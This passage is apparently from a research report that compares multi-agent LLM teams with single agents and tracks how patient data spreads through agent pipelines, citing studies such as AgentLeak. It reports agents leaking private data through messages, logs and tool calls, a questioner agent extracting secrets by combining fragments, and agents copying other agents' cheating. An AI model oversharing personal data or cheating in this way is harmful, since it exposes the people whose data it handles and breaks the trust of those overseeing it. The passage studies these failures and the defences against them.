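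A gain of 0.05 in AUROC has a modest practical effect. Suppose the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, and the pipeline retries the answers with the highest scores. If it retries 10% of right answers, raising AUROC from 0.65 to 0.70 increases the share of wrong answers it catches from about 23% to 29%. With the 80% accurate agent from the reviewer example, the same gain raises final accuracy from 82.1% to 83.1%.

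Ganguly and colleagues tested only teams of four agents on question answering, using Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. The method also needs past runs with known correct answers for training, and it can score a handoff only after the receiving agent has responded. It can therefore flag the hospital's booking for review before the confirmation goes out, but it can't stop the booking agent from reading a bad summary.

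## Agent teams compared with single agents

A team usually makes more model calls than the single agent it replaces, so a higher score may come from the extra computation rather than the teamwork. In one set of tests that *PACE* re-examined, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they had read one another's messages, was right 74.7% of the time and used fewer calls than the debate.

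### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives the agent team and the single agent the same model, tools and budget. Matching the budget is hard because it can refer to any of the six resources that *PACE* lists: thinking tokens (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools and checkers. No experiment can equalise all six, so *PACE* proposes separate tests for crediting a team with a gain and for ruling one out. Researchers can credit the team only if it outscores a single-agent system that used at least as much of the chosen resource. They can rule out a gain only if a single-agent system scored at least as well as the team while using no more of that resource.

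The choice of resource changes the size of the overhead. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) measured one system in five ways:

| Measure, per question | Single agent | Team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 17,580 | 27,470 | 1.56 |
| Output tokens | 809 | 1,535 | 1.90 |
| Model calls | – | – | 1.70 |
| Cost | $0.0095 | $0.0193 | 2.02 |
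| Time to full answer | 14.7 s | 19.2 s | 1.31 |

Time rose least because some of the agents ran in parallel. Cost rose more than either input or output tokens, which couldn't happen if each type had a single fixed price. The team probably had a smaller share of cheap cached input, or used more expensive models for some calls.

Whether a single agent or a team is more efficient can depend on the measure. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), the single agent used more total tokens than the team, but cost about half as much and finished in 40 seconds, compared with the team's 130. Most of the single agent's extra tokens were cached.

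Comparing agent teams with single agents requires giving them the same tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent runs used an average of 121,000 tokens and multi-agent runs 63,000, but the tasks differed, so these figures can't show that teams use fewer tokens.

### Google's 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent parallel agents, an orchestrator with subagents, a peer debate and a hybrid. The agents had the same tools and task prompts in every arrangement, and ran on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models from 2025 or earlier. The first version of the study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the current version covers 260 on six.

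The table gives average success rates. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Orchestrator, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55% (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | Debate, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21% (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Debate, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56% (−11%) |
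| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Orchestrator, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Relative changes also make gains from a low starting point look larger. In percentage points, the biggest gain was 28, in finance, and the biggest loss was 40, in planning.

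The traces suggest why these two benchmarks differ so much. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six stone blocks into place and crafted the item. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting to three agents, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In finance, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and covered neither in depth. Three subagents could study regulatory news, filings and business operations at the same time, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

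### Overhead and error amplification

Two sets of figures from this study are widely quoted and easy to misread. The table shows them beside the success rates and turn counts that Kim and colleagues report, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. The last column gives each team's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Success | Turns | Overhead | Error amplification, from traces | Ratio of failure rates |
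|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The overhead percentages are calculated from turns. The hybrid team averaged 44.3 turns and the single agent 7.2, so the hybrid's overhead is (44.3 − 7.2)/7.2 = 515%. Elsewhere the paper treats the same percentages as token overhead, giving teams "1.6–6.2×" the single agent's token budget. But it also states that all systems had matched budgets, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

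These statements conflict if they all refer to total tokens. The single agent and the hybrid had almost the same success rate, but the single agent scored 67.7 for success per 1,000 tokens and the hybrid scored 13.6, which suggests that the hybrid used nearly five times as many tokens. The teams may have written roughly as much reasoning as the single agent while reading far more text.

The limits on steps don't look equal either. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of iterations, but their listed settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and three subagents up to 45 in total (three each in up to five rounds). Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found no token ceiling enforced during each of the study's runs, only a matched average.

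Under the rule from *PACE*, the teams' extra turns make their gains more doubtful than their losses. The teams did worse at planning despite taking more turns, so the extra turns can't account for that result. But in finance, a single agent with 27 turns instead of 7 might also have read more filings, so some of the 80.8% gain may come from the extra turns.

The current paper defines the error amplification of 17.2 as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the traces. In a January 2026 post about the earlier version, Kim and colleagues described the figure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. It can't be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

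Independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and the other teams' failure rates were within 3% of the single agent's. These ratios seem to be based on success rates from the four original benchmarks, because three of the five rates match the averages for those benchmarks. Including all six benchmarks gives ratios of about 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for the orchestrator, which leads to the same conclusion.

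The trace-based amplification figure also did not significantly predict success (p = 0.66) once the analysis included other features of the team and task. But this test was weak because each arrangement has one amplification value for all tasks and models, so the analysis could hardly separate amplification from other differences between arrangements.

More modest evidence suggests that checking helps. Kim and colleagues report that teams whose agents checked one another's work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more.

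### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts success from the model, the task and the arrangement. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at z = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the formula predicts that more agents will lower performance.

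The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The researchers ran two checks on the whole regression. One accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark, which mean that 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide less evidence than 260 independent experiments. The other corrected for testing 19 effects at once.

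| Finding | Original p | Allowing for shared benchmarks | Correcting for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is higher where a single agent does well | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| More agents help less where a single agent does well | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| The effect of a team's efficiency depends on the number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |

Only the first finding passes both checks. It shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for every arrangement. It does not confirm, as Kim and colleagues claim, that the benefit of teams runs out as single agents improve. The second finding, which produces the threshold, fails both checks.

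The threshold did better in a direct test on the two benchmarks added later, correctly predicting in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. On software repair, for example, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in its best teams, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75% to 70%. But each score is based on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points.

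Such noise can create the predicted pattern by itself. If a single agent scores low by chance on its 20 tasks, its baseline is too low, and the team's gain, measured from that baseline, is too high. Yang and Shi prove that even if the true gain is unrelated to the baseline, a plot of gain against baseline will have a slope of −(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in baselines that reflects real differences. If λ is 0.9, the team's gain will appear to fall by one point for every 10 extra points of baseline.

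The regression explains 37% of the variation in held-out results, down from 51% in the earlier version with four benchmarks. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on web research, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid would do best, when either an orchestrator or a debate did better.

### A test in customer service

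Yang and Shi tested the threshold in customer conversations, which the original study had left out. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations about flights, shop orders and phone problems. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The team could write up to four times the number of tokens that was enough for the single agent in three quarters of its conversations.

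The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In two combinations, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, where the threshold predicts a benefit from using a team, but the team still did worse by 13 and 22 points. Part of the loss came from the budget ceiling. With Gemini 3 Flash on phone problems, the success rate fell from 91.3% with a single agent to 10.7% with the team, and 68% of the team's conversations ran out of budget. When the researchers removed the ceiling in three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

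The team also had a design flaw that left its orchestrator without access to the descriptions of the database tools, and only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written as a result. A fix raised that to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. Their results are good evidence against relying on the 45% rule in a new setting, but weaker evidence against customer-service teams in general.

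### Fifty web apps with current models

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested much newer models on a task that is easier to divide. In October 2026, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 complete web applications from written specifications, both alone and as the lead of a team, with up to five subagents at once. Each model ran at its medium and maximum reasoning-effort settings. The score is the share of interface tests that the finished app passed.

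| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Mean cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | Single | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | Single | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
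| | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was the only statistically significant difference in score among the four (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4, p = 0.005), and it would remain significant after a correction for four comparisons. The other differences ranged from −0.3 to +3.4 points.

Most of the extra cost came from cached input, as expected when several agents each resend a growing history. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per app and their lead read another 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent. The mean cost of these teams includes an estimate of about $189 for one team that ran out of time while still checking its work.

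The two models also organised their teams differently, which helps explain why using a team saved time for Sol but made Opus slower. Sol divided the app among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually wrote a shared description of how the parts would fit together, then started builder and tester subagents in successive batches.

A developer using Sol at medium effort could also raise the score by choosing maximum effort. Using a team added 7.3 points for $1.85, or about 25 cents a point. Maximum effort without a team added 11.4 points for $3.60, or about 32 cents a point, and took three times as long. Switching models worked at least as well as either option. One Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, about the same score as Sol's best team at less than half the price.

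Vals AI ran each of the eight setups once. The averages over 50 apps are still informative, but it's impossible to tell from a single run whether a team did well on a particular app because the app suits teams or because the team was lucky. The teams also had no spending limit, so the gain for Sol reflects the combined effect of using a team and having a larger budget.

### What happens at equal budgets

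Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start with a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team writes from C. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reader of C therefore makes no more mistakes than a perfect reader of M. The argument no longer guarantees that the single agent does at least as well as the team if the single agent uses its context badly. A team that extracts the right passages may then preserve more information than the single agent uses.

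Tran and Kiela at Stanford compared single agents with five team designs on questions that combine several facts, using four models from 2025 and giving each system the same number of thinking tokens. With 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% on average and an ordinary single agent 29.0%, but they discount this result because 100 tokens were too few for either to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate, the best team, 38.0%. At this and larger budgets, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

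Across 96 comparisons that *PACE* took from the study, the teams averaged only 0.7 points below the single agent. But the thinking-token budgets excluded prompts and final answers, and a team has more of both, so a single agent with the same number of thinking tokens uses fewer tokens in total. The budgets were also hard to enforce on Gemini models. A single Gemini agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of its budget, while a team's several calls produced more, which probably raised the teams' scores relative to the single agent's.

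In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about teams. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and compared methods by estimated processing time. One method was mixture-of-agents, in which several agents answer separately, further layers of agents read those answers and write improved ones, and a final agent combines them.

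| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 64.3% |
| Vote among independent answers | 68.7% |
| Debate, four agents and two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents, five agents and four layers | 71.4% |

At comparable processing time, debate beat voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. These advantages are tentative because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points and the comparison uses the best of many settings for each method. Voting was the better choice with less than about three times the computation of one answer.

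Both findings can be correct because the studies made different comparisons. Tran and Kiela compared a team with one long chain of reasoning, using models that can reason at length before they answer. Wunderlich and colleagues compared a team with a vote, using a model that was not trained to reason this way. Reading other agents' answers may give such a model some of the reflection that a reasoning model does alone.

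The result may also depend on the model's size. *PACE* repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family, and counted tokens. Debate scored 56.7%, while a vote of 16 answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points less than voting would have with the same number of tokens. After debate, the agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent agents.

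Across the published studies that *PACE* examined, teams scored an average of 4.2 points below single-agent systems that either took a vote over several answers or had a matched budget, and failed to beat them in 74% of the comparisons. Many earlier wins depended on a weak baseline. Of 123 teams that had beaten a single answer, 53 failed to beat a vote. However, six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams sceptically, so these proportions may not hold for the field as a whole.

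### A search for software vulnerabilities

Anthropic compared independent agents with agents that worked together, which isolates the effect of coordination better than comparing a team with a single agent. The independent agents each searched an assigned piece of code for security flaws. In the team setup, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to search in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings. Another agent then decided which findings were new and valid.

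With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, while the coordinated agents found 266 using 27 million. The independent agents used about 310,000 tokens per vulnerability and the coordinated agents about 100,000, so coordination appears to have tripled the number of vulnerabilities found per token.

But the coordinated agents searched a larger area. About half of their findings came from outside the core directories, where Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per finding. The coordinated agents' apparent advantage may therefore come mostly from being free to search where flaws were easier to find, and independent agents could have been given the same freedom.

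The methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common. The independent agents found 9 that the larger group missed despite having four times the token budget, so assigned search areas still had some value. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to prevail in future, but this experiment did not measure its effect separately.

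### Which tasks favour a team

A team of agents is easiest to justify when the parts of a task need little information from one another. This is true of financial research and the vulnerability search. At the hospital, it is true of comparing four booking systems but not of booking one patient's visit.

When there is a deadline, a team can be worth using for its speed alone. In *RoboTeam* (2026), which tests the control of many robot arms, three multi-agent systems were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as a single agent on the median task that both completed. With the largest groups of robots, the single agent took 22.0 hours on the median task and a hierarchical team took 5.5. The teams used more tokens, but a system that created extra agents only when they could share the work avoided much of that increase. The hierarchical team used 1.9 times as many tokens as this adaptive system and was only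 1.3 times as fast.

Teams may also help when one agent can't make good use of all the material. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that Tran and Kiela deliberately corrupted the input text, and structured teams overtook the single agent when the corruption was severe. This agrees with their theory, but heavily corrupted text is an artificial substitute for a long, untidy document.

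Splitting evidence among several agents can lower accuracy and use more tokens when one agent could read all of it. *PACE* gave five agents different parts of the evidence for a four-way choice. Their debate was right 18.2% of the time and used about 23,600 tokens, while one agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. Debate beat a vote among agents that never communicated, which was right 1.0% of the time using a similar number of tokens. But agents that received messages about unrelated questions scored higher still, at 24.8%, so debate's advantage over voting doesn't show that the debaters used one another's evidence.

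A team can help more when a single agent scores low, as with Sol at medium effort, but using a better model may take less computation. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, no arrangement of Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, while one answer from the 70B model scored 64.3% and took less computation than the most elaborate 8B arrangements.

A reliable outside check, such as a test suite, can make a team's revisions worthwhile. A single agent can also revise its work until the tests pass, so the comparison is fair only if both have the same check.

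The number of tools poorly predicts whether an agent team will beat a single agent. In tests by Kim and colleagues, debate beat the single agent by 3.5 points on the office benchmark, which had the most tools (16), while the orchestrator scored 6.6 points below the single agent on the command-line benchmark, which had only two. Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that tool-heavy tasks suffer most from coordination.

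## Where private data goes inside a pipeline

A pipeline copies personal data each time one agent passes text to another, but the user sees only the final message. Checking only that message can miss most of the places the data has gone.

### One patient's record, copy by copy

The hospital's patient needs a follow-up visit after knee surgery, takes a blood thinner and can only come in the morning. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a test of privacy in multi-agent systems, lists seven channels where such data can appear. The table shows the patient's record in each of these channels, as well as in the agents' prompts and at the model provider.

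| Place | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| Prompts | All forty pages in the record agent's second call; the summary in the insurance and booking agents' calls |
| Messages between agents | The summary, the insurance result and the booking report |
| Shared memory | The summary again, if the agents save notes in a common store |
| Tool arguments | Name, plan number and type of surgery in the query to the insurer |
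| Tool results | The full record and the insurer's reply |
| Logs | Every prompt, message and tool call, if the hospital keeps full traces |
| Files | The calendar entry and a saved copy of the confirmation |
| Final output | The date, place and reason for the visit |
| Model provider | The input and output of all eight calls, for as long as the provider keeps them |

The blood thinner appears in the input of six of the eight calls: the record agent's second call, both of the insurance agent's and all three of the booking agent's. The insurance and booking agents don't need this information. Splitting the job keeps the full record out of most calls, but gives whatever is in the summary to more agents.

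### Exposure, leakage and harm

Exposure means private data is present in a channel. Leakage means it is present where the rules for the task forbid it. The record agent has to read the record, so the mention of the blood thinner in its context is only exposure. The same words in the booking agent's context are leakage if the hospital's rules limit that agent to what it needs for a booking. Harm begins when someone without permission, such as a thief who obtains the logs, reads or exploits the data.

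One way to set such rules is to use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but would not expect a loan officer to receive. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the data is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A filter that looks only for sensitive words lacks most of this information.

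Current agents often misjudge which data they should share in a given context. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks that they could complete without revealing protected data. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. On average, agents leaked credit-card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time, so they were much better at protecting data that looks private in any setting. The researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing without asking for it, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The study also tested single agents rather than multi-agent pipelines.

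### How copies add up to a breach

Suppose 20 organisations hold a copy of the patient's data, and each has a 1% chance of a breach, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

Twenty copies held by one provider share its staff, passwords and security flaws, so their risks aren't independent. If a single break-in would expose all of them, the chance of a breach is still 1%. The expected number of exposed copies is 0.2, the same as with twenty independent providers, but all twenty would be exposed together. The chance of a breach falls in between when providers are partly dependent, for example when two software companies rent servers from the same cloud provider.

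If every copy of the data contains a patient's secret, one breach is enough to expose it, so the number of organizations holding the data matters more than the number of copies. Adding a fifth agent on the same provider's model creates more copies but doesn't give the data to another organization, while adding a tool run by another company does. More copies at one organization can still raise the risk if they end up in less protected systems, such as a log that many employees can open.

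### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues created 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, legal work and corporate work. Each has a task, a vault of private fields and a list of the fields the task requires. A field went on the list only if both expert raters considered it at least probably required. The median vault has 29 fields, of which the task requires three. Half of the scenarios are ordinary tasks, and the other half include an attack, such as malicious web content or a compromised tool.

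The researchers ran the scenarios on five models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Excluding 21 incomplete runs left 4,979 traces. Each trace compares a single agent with a team of two, a coordinator and a worker, on the same task and model. AgentLeak can record all seven channels, but the large-scale analysis covers only final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory.

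The detection method has three stages:

1. Software searches for unique marker strings planted in the private data.
2. It searches for known formats, such as social security numbers and diagnosis codes.
3. A language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, judges whether the remaining text reveals a private field in other words, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a code.

On 1,000 test passages, the full method found 93.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the clean passages. Searching for markers alone found only 8% of the leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leakage rates lower bounds because the method misses some leaks, but false alarms also push the rates up. If the error rates from the test passages held for whole runs, the true leakage rate would be about 25% instead of 27.2% for the teams' final outputs and about 72% instead of 68.8% for their messages, which would widen the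 gap between the two.

| Where private data leaked | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| At least one of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Teams leaked less than the single agent in their final outputs, perhaps partly because the coordinator received more structured instructions. In 41.7% of all team runs, the final output was clean but a message or shared memory contained a leak. An audit of final outputs alone would miss these runs, which make up about 61% of the runs with any leak. The 41.7% is a share of all team runs, not of violations as the paper describes it.

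Every model leaked more in messages than in final outputs. The rates were 28.1% in messages and 3.3% in final outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76.8% and 17.2% for GPT-4o, and 96.2% and 47.5% for Mistral Large. In healthcare scenarios, messages leaked private data in 87.1% of runs. A smaller test, with 100 scenarios per model, found private data in tool arguments in 62% to 86% of scenarios and in logs more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tool arguments and 85% for logs. The rates for logs are higher partly because logs can include reasoning about data the agent then decides not to send.

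### How well the defences worked

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested defences on a separate set of attack-free tasks, chosen for being likely to cause disclosure.

| Defence | Leakage in final output | Leakage in messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
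| Output sanitiser | 1% | 31% |

PromptGuard and LlamaGuard are ready-made safety filters from Meta. Like the output sanitiser, they protected the final output well but made almost no difference inside the pipeline, because by default they don't check messages between agents.

The researchers then filtered messages and shared memory, masking every private field that the task did not require. In 120 scenarios, the filter cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The filter took its lists of private and necessary fields from the scenario. A hospital would have to write those lists itself, and its filter would have to recognise the data in free text. Under a stricter rule that barred agents from sharing any sensitive data, they completed only 35% to 65% of their tasks in another 50 scenarios.

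### What the 68.8% means

A run counts as leaking if even one unnecessary field appears, and a median vault has 26 such fields. If each had an independent 4.4% chance of appearing in a message, 69% of runs would leak. The headline rate could therefore come from agents that often pass on whole records or from agents that usually disclose one unnecessary detail.

Sharma and colleagues instead measured the share of inappropriate personal details that an agent revealed. In their six-turn conversations between two agents, Qwen3 4B had the highest average, at 4.7%. Although this is far below 68.8%, it can still mean several disclosures per conversation, because each simulated user had about 147 personal details.

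AgentLeak's rule about internal sharing is also strict. A note passed between two agents in the same hospital account arguably reaches nobody new, particularly if both run on the same provider's model. El Yagoubi and colleagues reply that unnecessary sharing violates the principle of data minimisation and gives an attacker more places to look. They don't claim that every such message breaches confidentiality. Their result is good evidence that models passed on more than the task required, but it doesn't show how often anyone was harmed.

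How often messages leak in ordinary use is also uncertain. In a smaller sample of tasks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs across four agent frameworks. The paper attributes the higher overall rate of 68.8% to attacks. But in the main data, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with a strong one, so attacks can't explain the difference. The samples or test set-ups may have differed in some other way.

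### Larger teams and newer models

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios with teams of two to ten agents. With Qwen3-32B, between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios had an unauthorised disclosure, whatever the topology. The topology mainly changed who received the data. In scenarios without attacks, private data reached agents outside the original pair 35.3% of the time with a coordinator and six workers, and 49.9% of the time in a two-level hierarchy of seven agents. The researchers gave the added agents no permission to see private fields, so any private data that reached them counted as a leak, even if it might have helped with their work.

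The model made a large difference. In teams of more than two, the rate at which private data reached the added agents was:

| Model | Range across topologies |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.3–11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4–23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3–49.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.1–65.8% |

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. GPT-5 mini, from 2025, leaked far more than Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024. Gemini 3.7 Flash leaked least overall but had the same weakness Guo and colleagues found. It passed on structured identifiers such as social security numbers at most 3.7% of the time, but internal notes 36.4% of the time and criminal history 63.6%. For the hospital, this suggests a phrase such as "anxious about surgery" is more likely to spread than the patient's insurance number.

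The choice of framework also affects how often private data leaks. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same tasks and model in eight frameworks. Four leaked private data in 21% to 43% of the recorded events, and the other four in less than 0.7%. Frameworks differ in what they pass on by default, so a developer can change how far data spreads without changing the model or the agents' instructions.

Models may also disclose more private data when they write for a machine. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested four models from 2024 by telling them that their reply would go either to a person or to an AI agent. Private data appeared in 83.3% of replies to people and 94.8% of replies to agents. The prompts were designed to elicit private data, and in a test without adversarial prompts the rate was 12%. The difference between people and agents almost disappeared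 when the models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, describing the reader as a human engineer also increased disclosure, with no clear difference between the engineer and the agent. The technical setting may therefore matter more than whether the reader is an AI.

Longer conversations gave agents more chances to leak private data. In tests with small open models, Sharma and colleagues found up to three times as much leakage after six turns as after one. Models that shared more of what the task required also shared more of what they should have withheld. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents disclosed more after seeing other agents disclose information, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheating.

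### When harmless fragments reveal a secret

Private information can be inferred even if no agent discloses it. Suppose one hospital agent's data shows that appointment 4471 is at the blood-thinner clinic, and another's includes the name of the patient with that appointment. Combining the two facts shows that a named person probably takes a blood thinner, which neither fact reveals by itself.

Removing the name may not be enough to hide whose record it is. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1 in 50 had knee surgery this year, 1 in 20 have a particular insurance plan and 1 in 25 live in a particular district. If these facts are independent, the expected number of patients who match all three is 10,000/(50 × 20 × 25) = 0.4. Someone who knows that a neighbour matches all three can be fairly sure that the record is the neighbour's.

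In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested 119 scenarios in which data was divided among several agents so that none could work out a private fact alone. In one, separate agents held customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Combining the three showed that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggested that he was worried about his heart.

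Another agent then questioned the data holders in turn. When the holders reasoned step by step but had no special defence, the questioner failed to learn the private fact in 31.1% of scenarios with Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5. Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for what to ask, so these results are close to a worst case.

In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests, by contrast, combining information never revealed a private fact. They checked 172,949 pairs of agents to see whether the two could jointly work out something neither had seen, and also looked for clues within and across channels. A language model flagged 550 possible cases, and the researchers rejected all of them after checking.

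The difference probably comes from the data. Patil and colleagues built tables linked by shared customer numbers, while AgentLeak's scenarios were not designed around such links. The risk is therefore greatest where agents hold linked records, as a hospital's agents usually do. Direct disclosure was the main problem in the more general scenarios.

Someone outside the pipeline can also combine the fragments. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested research agents that switched between a company's private files and the public web. An observer could often infer private facts about the company from the sequence of web queries alone. If a hospital agent searched for a rare operation, then for a drug interaction and then for clinics in a small town, the search company could learn more from the three queries together than from any one of them.

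### Distance and the spread of private memory

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how easily one agent could obtain private data from another's memory. They gave one agent a private document and had another seek the information in it during up to ten rounds of teamwork. The table shows the share of private items the second agent recovered in teams of six, averaged over different positions for the two agents.

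| Topology | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| Star with links between neighbours | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Ring | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

Densely connected teams leaked more with two of the three models. With GPT-4o, the differences between teams were about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so their ranking means little.

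Much of the chain's advantage comes from the distance between agents. When the document was at one end of the chain, the seeker recovered 21.8% of the private items when it was in the next position, 6.4% when it was three links away and 1.3% when it was at the far end. In the Llama tests, neighbours in a chain leaked about as much as agents in an all-to-all team, where everyone is a neighbour. A chain therefore doesn't help if the untrusted agent is next to the one with the record.

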